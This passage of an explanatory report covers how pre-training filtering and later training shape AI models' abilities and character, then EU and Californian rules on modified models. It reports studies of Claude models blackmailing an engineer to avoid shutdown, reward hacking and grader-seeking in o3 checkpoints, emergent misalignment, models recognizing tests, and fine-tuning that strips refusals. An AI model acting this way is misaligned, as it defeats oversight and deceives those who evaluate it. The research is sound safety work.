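In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The model had never refused those tasks, it had already had extensive reinforcement learning as an agent, and most of its failures came from poor use of time and tools. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the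 fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

This test is a much better basis for releasing a model than a refusal rate, but it doesn't establish the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that further pre-training on the documents the filter had removed might have added more capability. They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI's case for release rested partly on that comparison, because it argued that the model added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues also point out that successive releases could each pass such a test while the ability of open models rises step by step. The finding also covers only the methods available in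 August 2025, and people can apply later methods to the same downloaded model.

None of the filtering studies used an attacker this well funded. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50, at most 1/20,000 of the budget OpenAI imagined for an attacker.

### Better removal, and abilities that return

The evidence against late removal covers only the methods people have tried, and nobody has proved that a better one is impossible. Rathi and Radford describe a 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues used a model that had undergone unlearning to train a new one from scratch. The new model picked up the behavior the first model showed but not the capabilities it hid, and it matched a model trained only on harmless data. The method effectively achieves the same result as filtering the training data, but it requires a second training run.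 Lee and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 500 million parameters and with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning.

Developers can also prepare for removal during pre-training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine unwanted knowledge to a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, with some articles mislabeled, this method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other subjects better than filtering did. Even unlabeled biology articles mostly changed the chosen parameters. The late deletion works because of how the developer ran pre-training.

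Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only make undoing it harder. If so, a safeguard is useful when undoing it is harder than getting the capability some other way, such as by downloading an unfiltered model that is nearly as good. One developer's careful filtering may therefore achieve little unless others do the same.

Filtering is also weaker if reinforcement learning can rebuild the missing ability. In the controlled experiments, reinforcement learning usually failed when pre-training had left out an ingredient. A particular fact about a virus is one such ingredient, and checking an answer in biology may also take a laboratory. In hacking, by contrast, programs can check success automatically. The underlying skills are also the ones a good programmer needs, so removing them from the data would make the model less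 useful for ordinary work. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defense as an open problem for filtering.

Fine-tuning on related, harmless data can also restore part of an ability lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

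A language agent with a search tool can make up for missing knowledge more easily, since it can look up the facts, and reinforcement learning can make it better at using what it finds. The gpt-oss models come closest to a large-scale test. OpenAI filtered and reduced their biology data, then gave them extensive reinforcement learning, and they ended up as good at biology as their general ability would predict. The filter may have been too weak to matter, or the later training may have made up for the missing data. The comparison with o4-mini is consistent with both explanations.

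## Whether late training can set a model's values

Filtering a subject out of pre-training data can keep a model ignorant of it, but filtering can't make a model honest in the same way, because deceiving a user takes no specialist knowledge. Any model that can write a novel is able to lie, and whether it does depends on its propensities. People usually use "values" or "character" to mean a model's propensities when honesty, obedience and success at a task conflict, including in situations its developer never trained it on.

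Some researchers argue that a model's character comes largely from pre-training text, and that later training picks out one of the characters already there. Others have found that a small amount of fine-tuning can change behavior in almost every setting, or in almost none outside the training examples. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because how far a change spreads is a separate question from whether the developer can choose what spreads.

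### Stories about AI in the training data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as one. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering out most discussion of AI removed about 9% of the second model's training data. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic news articles, research papers and stories in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

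The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developer's goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training data | Questions covered by the synthetic documents | Questions not covered |
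|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% may reflect near-random choice as much as bad character. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by chance. For the covered questions, the model had seen an average of about 2,800 documents on each scenario, which is close to training on the answers. The 6% on questions with no matching documents is better evidence, although one AI model wrote both sets of questions from similar texts about AI safety.

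All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good behavior. The model trained on bad behavior ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behavior early may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, a developer can't predict a finished model's character from the amount of bad behavior in its pre-training data.

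The effect did not depend on starting early. When the researchers added the good-behavior documents only in the last billion tokens of training, using about a tenth as many as before, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. The experiment shows that documents can shape a model's propensities, but it gives little support to the idea that the earliest training fixes them.

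The comparison also favored pre-training, because the post-training safety data was mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The researchers used no reinforcement learning, and their models were too weak for tests in which a model has to act instead of picking an answer. The extra documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

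### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, offers one explanation of these results. It argues that a model must learn to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters in order to predict text. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. On this view, each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and training on it makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that prompt.

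In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule. If c is a possible character, x a prompt and y the response in the training data, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c).

Suppose a model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the Assistant being honest and 0.1% to it being malicious. In response to an ordinary request, an honest Assistant would write code with a hidden security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one would do so 50% of the time. One training example of such code raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to about 5%, and a second raises it to about 71%. But if the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, both would write it about equally often, so the example would barely change the probabilities.

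Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, but it matches emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model also advised a bored user to try expired medicines and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. The broad change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In a related experiment, training a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds made it express nineteenth-century opinions in general.

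Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe a study that found an internal feature controlling much of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. The same feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Another study found that the direction in a model's activity that marks it as an assistant already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased, because researchers can more easily interpret features that come from human text than any that post-training creates from scratch.

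Post-training can also affect what a model writes outside the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model gave the two outcomes about equal chances. So post-training changed more than which character speaks in the Assistant's turn, though this change is small compared with creating a hidden agent that runs the character.

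The persona account will probably explain less as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues point out that goal-directed behavior need not come from a character in a text, as with programs that teach themselves Go. They expect large-scale post-training to create more opportunities for such behavior to arise without a character, although they did not notice the persona account becoming less useful to them during 2025, when post-training expanded a lot.

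### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Tice and colleagues added documents before post-training, while Anthropic ran the most detailed published study of what later training can do to a commercial model's character. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mostly to a gap in safety training. That training was nearly all ordinary chats, but in the scenario the model worked alone with tools. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI systems behave in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as the persona account would predict.

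The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. This lowered the rate of misbehavior across three fictional dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and training on those lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

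A very different dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as the set of dilemmas, which had about 85 million. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives advice, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning rather than the topic.

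The separate audits matter more than the scores on the dilemmas. Training on near-copies of the test suppressed the behavior the test measured but did not reduce misbehavior on a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice also did better on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training directly on a safety test can therefore stop the test from revealing misbehavior while leaving most of that misbehavior in place.

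Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents like those Tice and colleagues used, including text about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well. This lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but only in environments meant to make the model harmless, which were the least likely to undo it. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

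OpenAI has reported broad improvement from reinforcement learning itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being in realistic conversations, which made up a small share of its later training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved scores on tests of deception and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task as intended). Harmful fine-tuning also eroded the trained traits less than in the comparison model. These results are encouraging for late training, although benchmarks written to detect known failures can't rule out other kinds of failure.

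### What heavy reinforcement learning rewards

Most reinforcement learning in a commercial model's training is meant to improve capability, and its effect on character is a by-product. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit hidden loopholes in four games built for the study, without being told to. A model might learn each loophole as a separate trick or, more worryingly, learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

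This is hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do the task properly whenever the grader rewards proper work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, about 20 million tokens for each copy. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The more the two copies differ in how they act, the more the model's behavior depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

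They first tested the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target each time on short coding tasks. Then they applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and 68 late in the run.

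The trend also appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests that used harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. The gap changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law. The late version was more sensitive to the grader than the early one, but not worse in every case. It broke its promise less often than the early version when it believed the grader valued honesty.

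The amount the models wrote about graders is a poor measure of this change. On tests for reward-seeking, both versions discussed the grader in about 30% of their written reasoning, yet the belief had far more effect on the late one. The results cover one family of models on coding-like tasks before safety training, so they don't show how a released product behaves. Højmark and colleagues expect standard safety training to have trouble removing reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety grader rewards will score well without changing its aim.

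*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis using a simpler model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough.

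A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model uses a trick specific to one kind of task in 1% of its attempts, reasons about the grader in 0.1%, and works normally in the rest. Each round of training multiplies the weight of the trick by 1.5 and of grader reasoning by 1.2, because both earn rewards more often than normal work. After 50 rounds on that task, the model uses the trick practically every time. If the 50 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only five rounds. Grader reasoning helps on every task, so it gets all 50 and ends up in about 90% of attempts. The example assumes that a habit learned on one kind of task carries over fully to the others, which may not be true in real training.

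Developers usually want varied training because it makes skills more general. Kutasov and colleagues found that varied environments also made safety training generalize better. Variety can therefore also spread an unwanted habit, and which effect is stronger depends on what the graders reward.

### Broad change that the developer did not choose

Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the account of persona selection, wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is surprising, given that a model praised Hitler after being trained on bad code. If a few thousand examples can make a model malicious in all contexts, a similar number of good examples might be expected to improve its behavior just as broadly.

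The most likely explanation is that training moves a model among tendencies it already has, and most training data fits several of them. Consider 10,000 examples of an AI declining to blackmail someone. An honest character would produce them, but so would a character that recognizes this kind of test, or one that ignores emails about other people's affairs. As in the insecure code case, an example that is equally likely under all three doesn't favor any of them. Training can fit the examples by strengthening whichever tendency is easiest to reach, and a narrow one is often enough. Answers that give reasons fit fewer characters, which may be why Kutasov and colleagues got so much more from training on them. Similarly, few decent characters would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user, so training on that code changed the model broadly.

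In *Echo Chamber*, reinforcement learning similarly strengthened some habits from pre-training over others, and sometimes the format it strengthened was the less accurate one. Character is harder to study than format because nobody has a list of the tendencies a large model starts with.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, full of tasks that reward cheating. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, "Hacker Opus" cheated inventively on benchmarks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet about as reliably as the ordinary model. The researchers could get it to do those things too if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The bad behavior apparently spread to anything that looked like a graded task, but no further. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training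 on overt reward hacking did increase misaligned behavior elsewhere, so the effects of this kind of training have varied.

To explain the difference, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suggests that reflexes, such as a clickbait style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while planned, goal-seeking behavior stays in settings where it is rewarded. This suggestion rests largely on the writer's own experience of using the models. A reader commenting on *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* proposes that pre-training text now contains many accounts of coding agents that cheat without being malicious, so cheating no longer suggests a malicious character. This fits the persona account well, and researchers could test it by pre-training models with and without such text.

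The persona account explains both results too easily. It attributes broad change to examples that implied a bad character and narrow change to examples that did not, but so far people have mostly judged which applies after seeing the outcome. Its best support comes from cases where someone changed the implied character and the behavior changed with it, as when adding a request for insecure code to the training examples removed the broad effect.

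Some effects of late training are already predictable. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method that uses reference runs to estimate, before a full run, when reward hacking will begin. Its forecasts still captured the timing and the ranking of training recipes when the model's size, the learning rate, the number of attempts or the order of the prompts changed. But knowing when cheating will start on graded tasks doesn't establish whether it will spread to a conversation about medicine.

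### When to do the safety work

Adding documents about good behavior before post-training is inexpensive, and Tice and colleagues' experiment with adding them late suggests that a developer can do it without training a new base model. A company that starts from someone else's base model could therefore use the method too. It seems most useful in situations that later safety training doesn't cover, where a model may fall back on patterns from its training text. The method did not protect models against emergent misalignment in Tice and colleagues' tests, and nobody has shown that its effect survives the amount of reinforcement learning used in current commercial models.

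Teaching reasons in post-training has better evidence, because Anthropic tested it on commercial models and checked them with separate audits. It also lets developers correct failures they discover late. Its main limit is that a model can learn to explain good conduct without behaving that way under pressure. Kutasov and colleagues found that better performance on questions about the constitution was correlated with lower blackmail rates, which suggests that the model learned more than recitation. However, it still gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

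The case for limiting heavy reinforcement learning rests on the o3 results and the theory of spreading traits. Some support comes from figures that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed a shared limit based on pre-training loss. Kaplan answered that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability index, so such a limit would not restrict reinforcement learning and might push developers toward it. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores also fell as the pre-trained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the larger models are also better at recognizing tests, which could lower the scores without any change in character.

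A blanket limit on reinforcement learning would hold back useful ability, since much of the recent gain comes from it, and bad graders may be more to blame for cheating than the amount of training. Better graders and direct training against cheating seem to help. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of cases for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, while several other developers' models were above 10%. Low rates on 25 scenarios are encouraging about the kinds of cheating people know how to look for, but they do not show whether a model avoids cheating because it is honest or because it expects the grader to object.

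These approaches work at different points in training, and a developer can use all of them. Their order matters if early differences grow during reinforcement learning, as in the selection arithmetic above. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues on this basis for concentrating on the model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning, when a slightly more common good habit may still displace a bad one. The argument comes from a toy model, but it gives developers a practical reason to use the documents and the reasoned examples before the long reinforcement learning run rather than only after it.

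Developers also need to test a model's character again at the end of training, in situations they did not train on. Even recent work often leaves this out. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it used AI agents to design safety training but did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

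## Who the law treats as the developer of a modified model

A company that runs months of reinforcement learning on another company's model can change both what the model can do and how it behaves. Lawmakers who place duties on developers have to decide when the company modifying the model also counts as a developer. Any rule they write implies a judgment about how much later training contributes. The European Union and the American states that have legislated mostly decide by counting computing operations, which a company can measure more easily than capabilities.

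### Providers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, calls the responsible company the provider. The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

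The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its provider also has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. The Commission, which enforces these rules, addressed this in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

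### The one-third test

According to the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few companies could easily tell whether they had done that, so the European Commission adds an indicative test based on compute. If C is the compute that trained the original model and M the compute that went into the modification, the modifier counts as a provider when

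M > C/3.

The law treats a modifier who has supplied more than a quarter of the total compute as the developer of the modified model, since a third of the original model's compute, C, is a quarter of the total, C + C/3.

The Commission chose a ratio because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Training on the same extra data therefore takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would apply more often to people who modify large models. With a ratio, the number of parameters cancels out. For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is around 3.3 trillion tokens of further training on text prediction. This conversion works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into generating attempts.

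A modifier may not know C, because developers often keep it secret. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the guidelines replace C with a fixed value: 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and 10^23 if it doesn't. The table shows two invented cases.

| Original model | Training compute | Threshold if the modifier knows it | Threshold if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
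|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Without systemic risk | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The less a modifier knows, the lower its threshold, by a factor of 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. This gives modifiers a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, but the test doesn't make the developer any more likely to answer. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), five compliance professionals list the difficulty of estimating compute among the test's main practical problems.

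For models with systemic risk, the guidelines also require companies to count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that isn't public. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, reward models and the training of any larger model it distills from. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%.

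For other models, only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates counts. It isn't obvious whether that includes the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which can be most of the total. Including it seems the better reading, because there would be nothing to update on without those attempts, but a modifier close to the threshold could argue otherwise.

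The exemption for distillation is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. Tests by Yue and colleagues suggest that a company that distills a strong model into someone else's weaker one may add more ability than a company that uses much more compute on reinforcement learning, yet the first company could still stay under the threshold.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, and the guidelines don't set out how much of that work it may leave to the original provider. This gap matters because nobody can sensibly evaluate a modification for dangerous capabilities without evaluating the whole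 model.

### The original provider's own training

The rules are different when the company that built the model does the later training. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, which it describes as the run meant to build the model's "general capabilities". If the provider then changes the model, before or after release, the Commission still treats it as the same model.

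If a developer turns its base model into a chatbot, then into a reasoning model, then into a coding agent, the Commission treats them all as one model, even if reinforcement learning used more compute than pre-training. The developer must keep its documents up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. If another company did the same training on the same base model, it could become the provider of a new one. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, because the original provider is already responsible for its own work. But it means that whether the law counts a model as new is a poor guide to whether any of its abilities are new.

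The difference also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline throughout a model's life. A developer that keeps improving an older model therefore seems to keep the later deadline. Endal and colleagues point out that the deadline is unclear for another company that substantially modifies the same model in the meantime, and that this company may owe documentation before the original provider does.

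When a developer lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, it is less clear who is modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case, and one important factor is who controls the model's weights.

### Three quarters of the compute

In 2025 the European Commission expected few modifiers to meet the test, which sets the threshold at a third of the base model's compute, and called it primarily forward-looking. Within a year Cursor had released Composer 2, built on a model from Moonshot, and reported supplying about three quarters of the total compute itself. A modifier with that share has used about three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the threshold. At the 85% share Cursor reported for Composer 2.5, it would be about 17 times the threshold.

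This is a calculation, not a legal ruling. Cursor's percentages may not cover the same operations as the guidelines, but the compute that counts under the guidelines would have to be less than a ninth of what the percentages imply to fall below the threshold. The test is also only indicative, so a company above the threshold could still argue that it hadn't changed the model significantly. Cursor could cite Composer 2's small gain on the public bug-fixing benchmark, while the Commission could cite its large gain on Cursor's own benchmark.

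The test can also treat companies that produce the same model differently, depending on how efficiently they train it. A company that produced the same model as Composer 2 with a tenth of Cursor's compute would use 0.3 times the base model's compute, just under the one-third threshold, so only Cursor would meet the test. As training methods improve, fewer modifications with a given effect will exceed a fixed ratio, unless companies use the saved compute for more training.

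The test also seems to apply to each modifier separately. If one company adds 30% of the original compute and passes the model to a second, which adds another 30%, neither exceeds the threshold, although together they have added nearly twice that amount.

### A cheap change that removes safeguards

Suppose someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on a million tokens of harmful conversations until it stops refusing. If the model was pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning takes about a ten-millionth of the original compute, and the one-third threshold is about three million times higher. Even the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed roughly 600 times as many tokens to reach a third of the pre-training data.

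The compute test therefore misses the modification that safety researchers worry about most. The underlying standard might still cover it, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself, and a model that no longer refuses to help with attacks is arguably riskier. Endal and colleagues read the guidelines as leaving this open.

But there are two reasons to think the European Commission would hold the original provider responsible. First, it justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. But a provider can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, and OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss. Second, the Commission rejects the argument that a model has no systemic risk because its provider has added safeguards. On that view, the risk comes from the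 capability, which the model had before anyone removed its refusals. This fits the evidence that late safety training mostly changes a model's propensities.

The practical weakness of this position is that the original provider of an open-weight model can foresee the removal of safeguards but can't prevent it after release, and the person who removes them may have no obligations under these rules.

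### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models have systemic risk received extra questions. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems with its provider.

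*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This could matter to modifiers because they may release a model long before anyone establishes how much compute went into it.

The EU has meanwhile amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, applicable from 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists its main changes, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that undress people in images, and none of them concerns the one-third test. (Mondaq also dates the general-purpose guidelines to July 2026, which is probably a misprint for 2025.)

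The deadlines matter here because the Act has a separate test for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

This test doesn't depend on training. In an example from CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a company uses a general chatbot to filter job applicants from their CVs. The company only writes a prompt, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, adds that this approach works poorly for general-purpose systems, since they have no assessed purpose to compare a change against. The AI Office is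 preparing guidelines on substantial modification, but the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Measuring the change itself

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and has left room for other criteria. One alternative is to test the original and modified models and compare the results. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. A tester can compare the models' capability profiles (how well each does on different kinds of task) or compare their answers question by question.

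Comparing score profiles can give a different result from comparing answers question by question, because a modification could leave every average unchanged and still make the model fail on questions the original got right. Suppose both models get 700 of 1,000 questions right, so a profile would show no change. If the modified model's successes were unrelated to the original's, both would be right on about 490 questions and both wrong on about 90, and they would differ on the other 420.

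Because thorough testing is slow and expensive, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, such as the fine-tuning method and the amount of data and compute. They propose experiments to find out which proxies predict a change in behavior, evidence the one-third test now lacks. They decline to set a threshold for either approach because they think the choice depends on law and policy, and they see no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one.

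Measuring capabilities directly is the more sensible basis for a rule about them, but a regulator would first have to choose the benchmarks, the number of attempts and the amount of elicitation, and companies would argue about each choice. For example, a modified model that no longer refuses requests looks very different from the original unless the tester removes the original's refusals too.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss whether a provider could plan for modifications by calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior. They know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on the original developer alone, because the developer can test particular attacks but can't guarantee a limit on how much someone else's training will change the model.

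### Joining compute with consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a two-part test. One part is a compute threshold. The other, which they call consequence scanning, checks whether the modification introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. They borrow Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are.

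They apply it to cases that a test based only on compute would miss. In one, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports that include several accusations against members of one organization, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. In another, human-feedback training omits the warning signs of a psychological crisis, and the model gives a suicidal user harmful advice. Both changes would take very little compute. According to Endal and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg count fine-tuning, distillation, changes to the architecture and jailbreaking through a model's parameters as substantial, while changes to prompts or to the documents a model can search usually are not.

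This test would cover fine-tuning that removes safeguards with little compute, which is its main advantage over the one-third rule. Its drawback is that companies would be less sure whether they count as providers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records can calculate its compute in an afternoon, but it could spend weeks looking for consequences and still not know whether a regulator would agree with its conclusion. If nearly all fine-tuning counts as substantial, many small companies would become providers. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler procedures for small firms, which would reduce the paperwork but not the uncertainty.

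They also propose keeping a copy of the original model so that testers can trace the source of a harmful output. If the original doesn't produce the output under standard tests, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modifier. This works well for the false accusation, because the information came from the modifier's data. It works less well when the modifier has only made an existing ability easier to reach, because standard tests of the original may not reveal that ability. Also testing the original after light fine-tuning would make the comparison much more informative.

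### California and New York

American states have used fixed amounts of compute instead of a ratio. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by moving compute from pre-training to later stages.

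To count as a frontier developer, a person must also have used, or intend to use, that much compute to train the model. The natural reading is that when someone fine-tunes another company's frontier model, the original compute doesn't count toward their total, so the law covers them only if their own training is large enough. A frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so its own later training can create a new reporting duty. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

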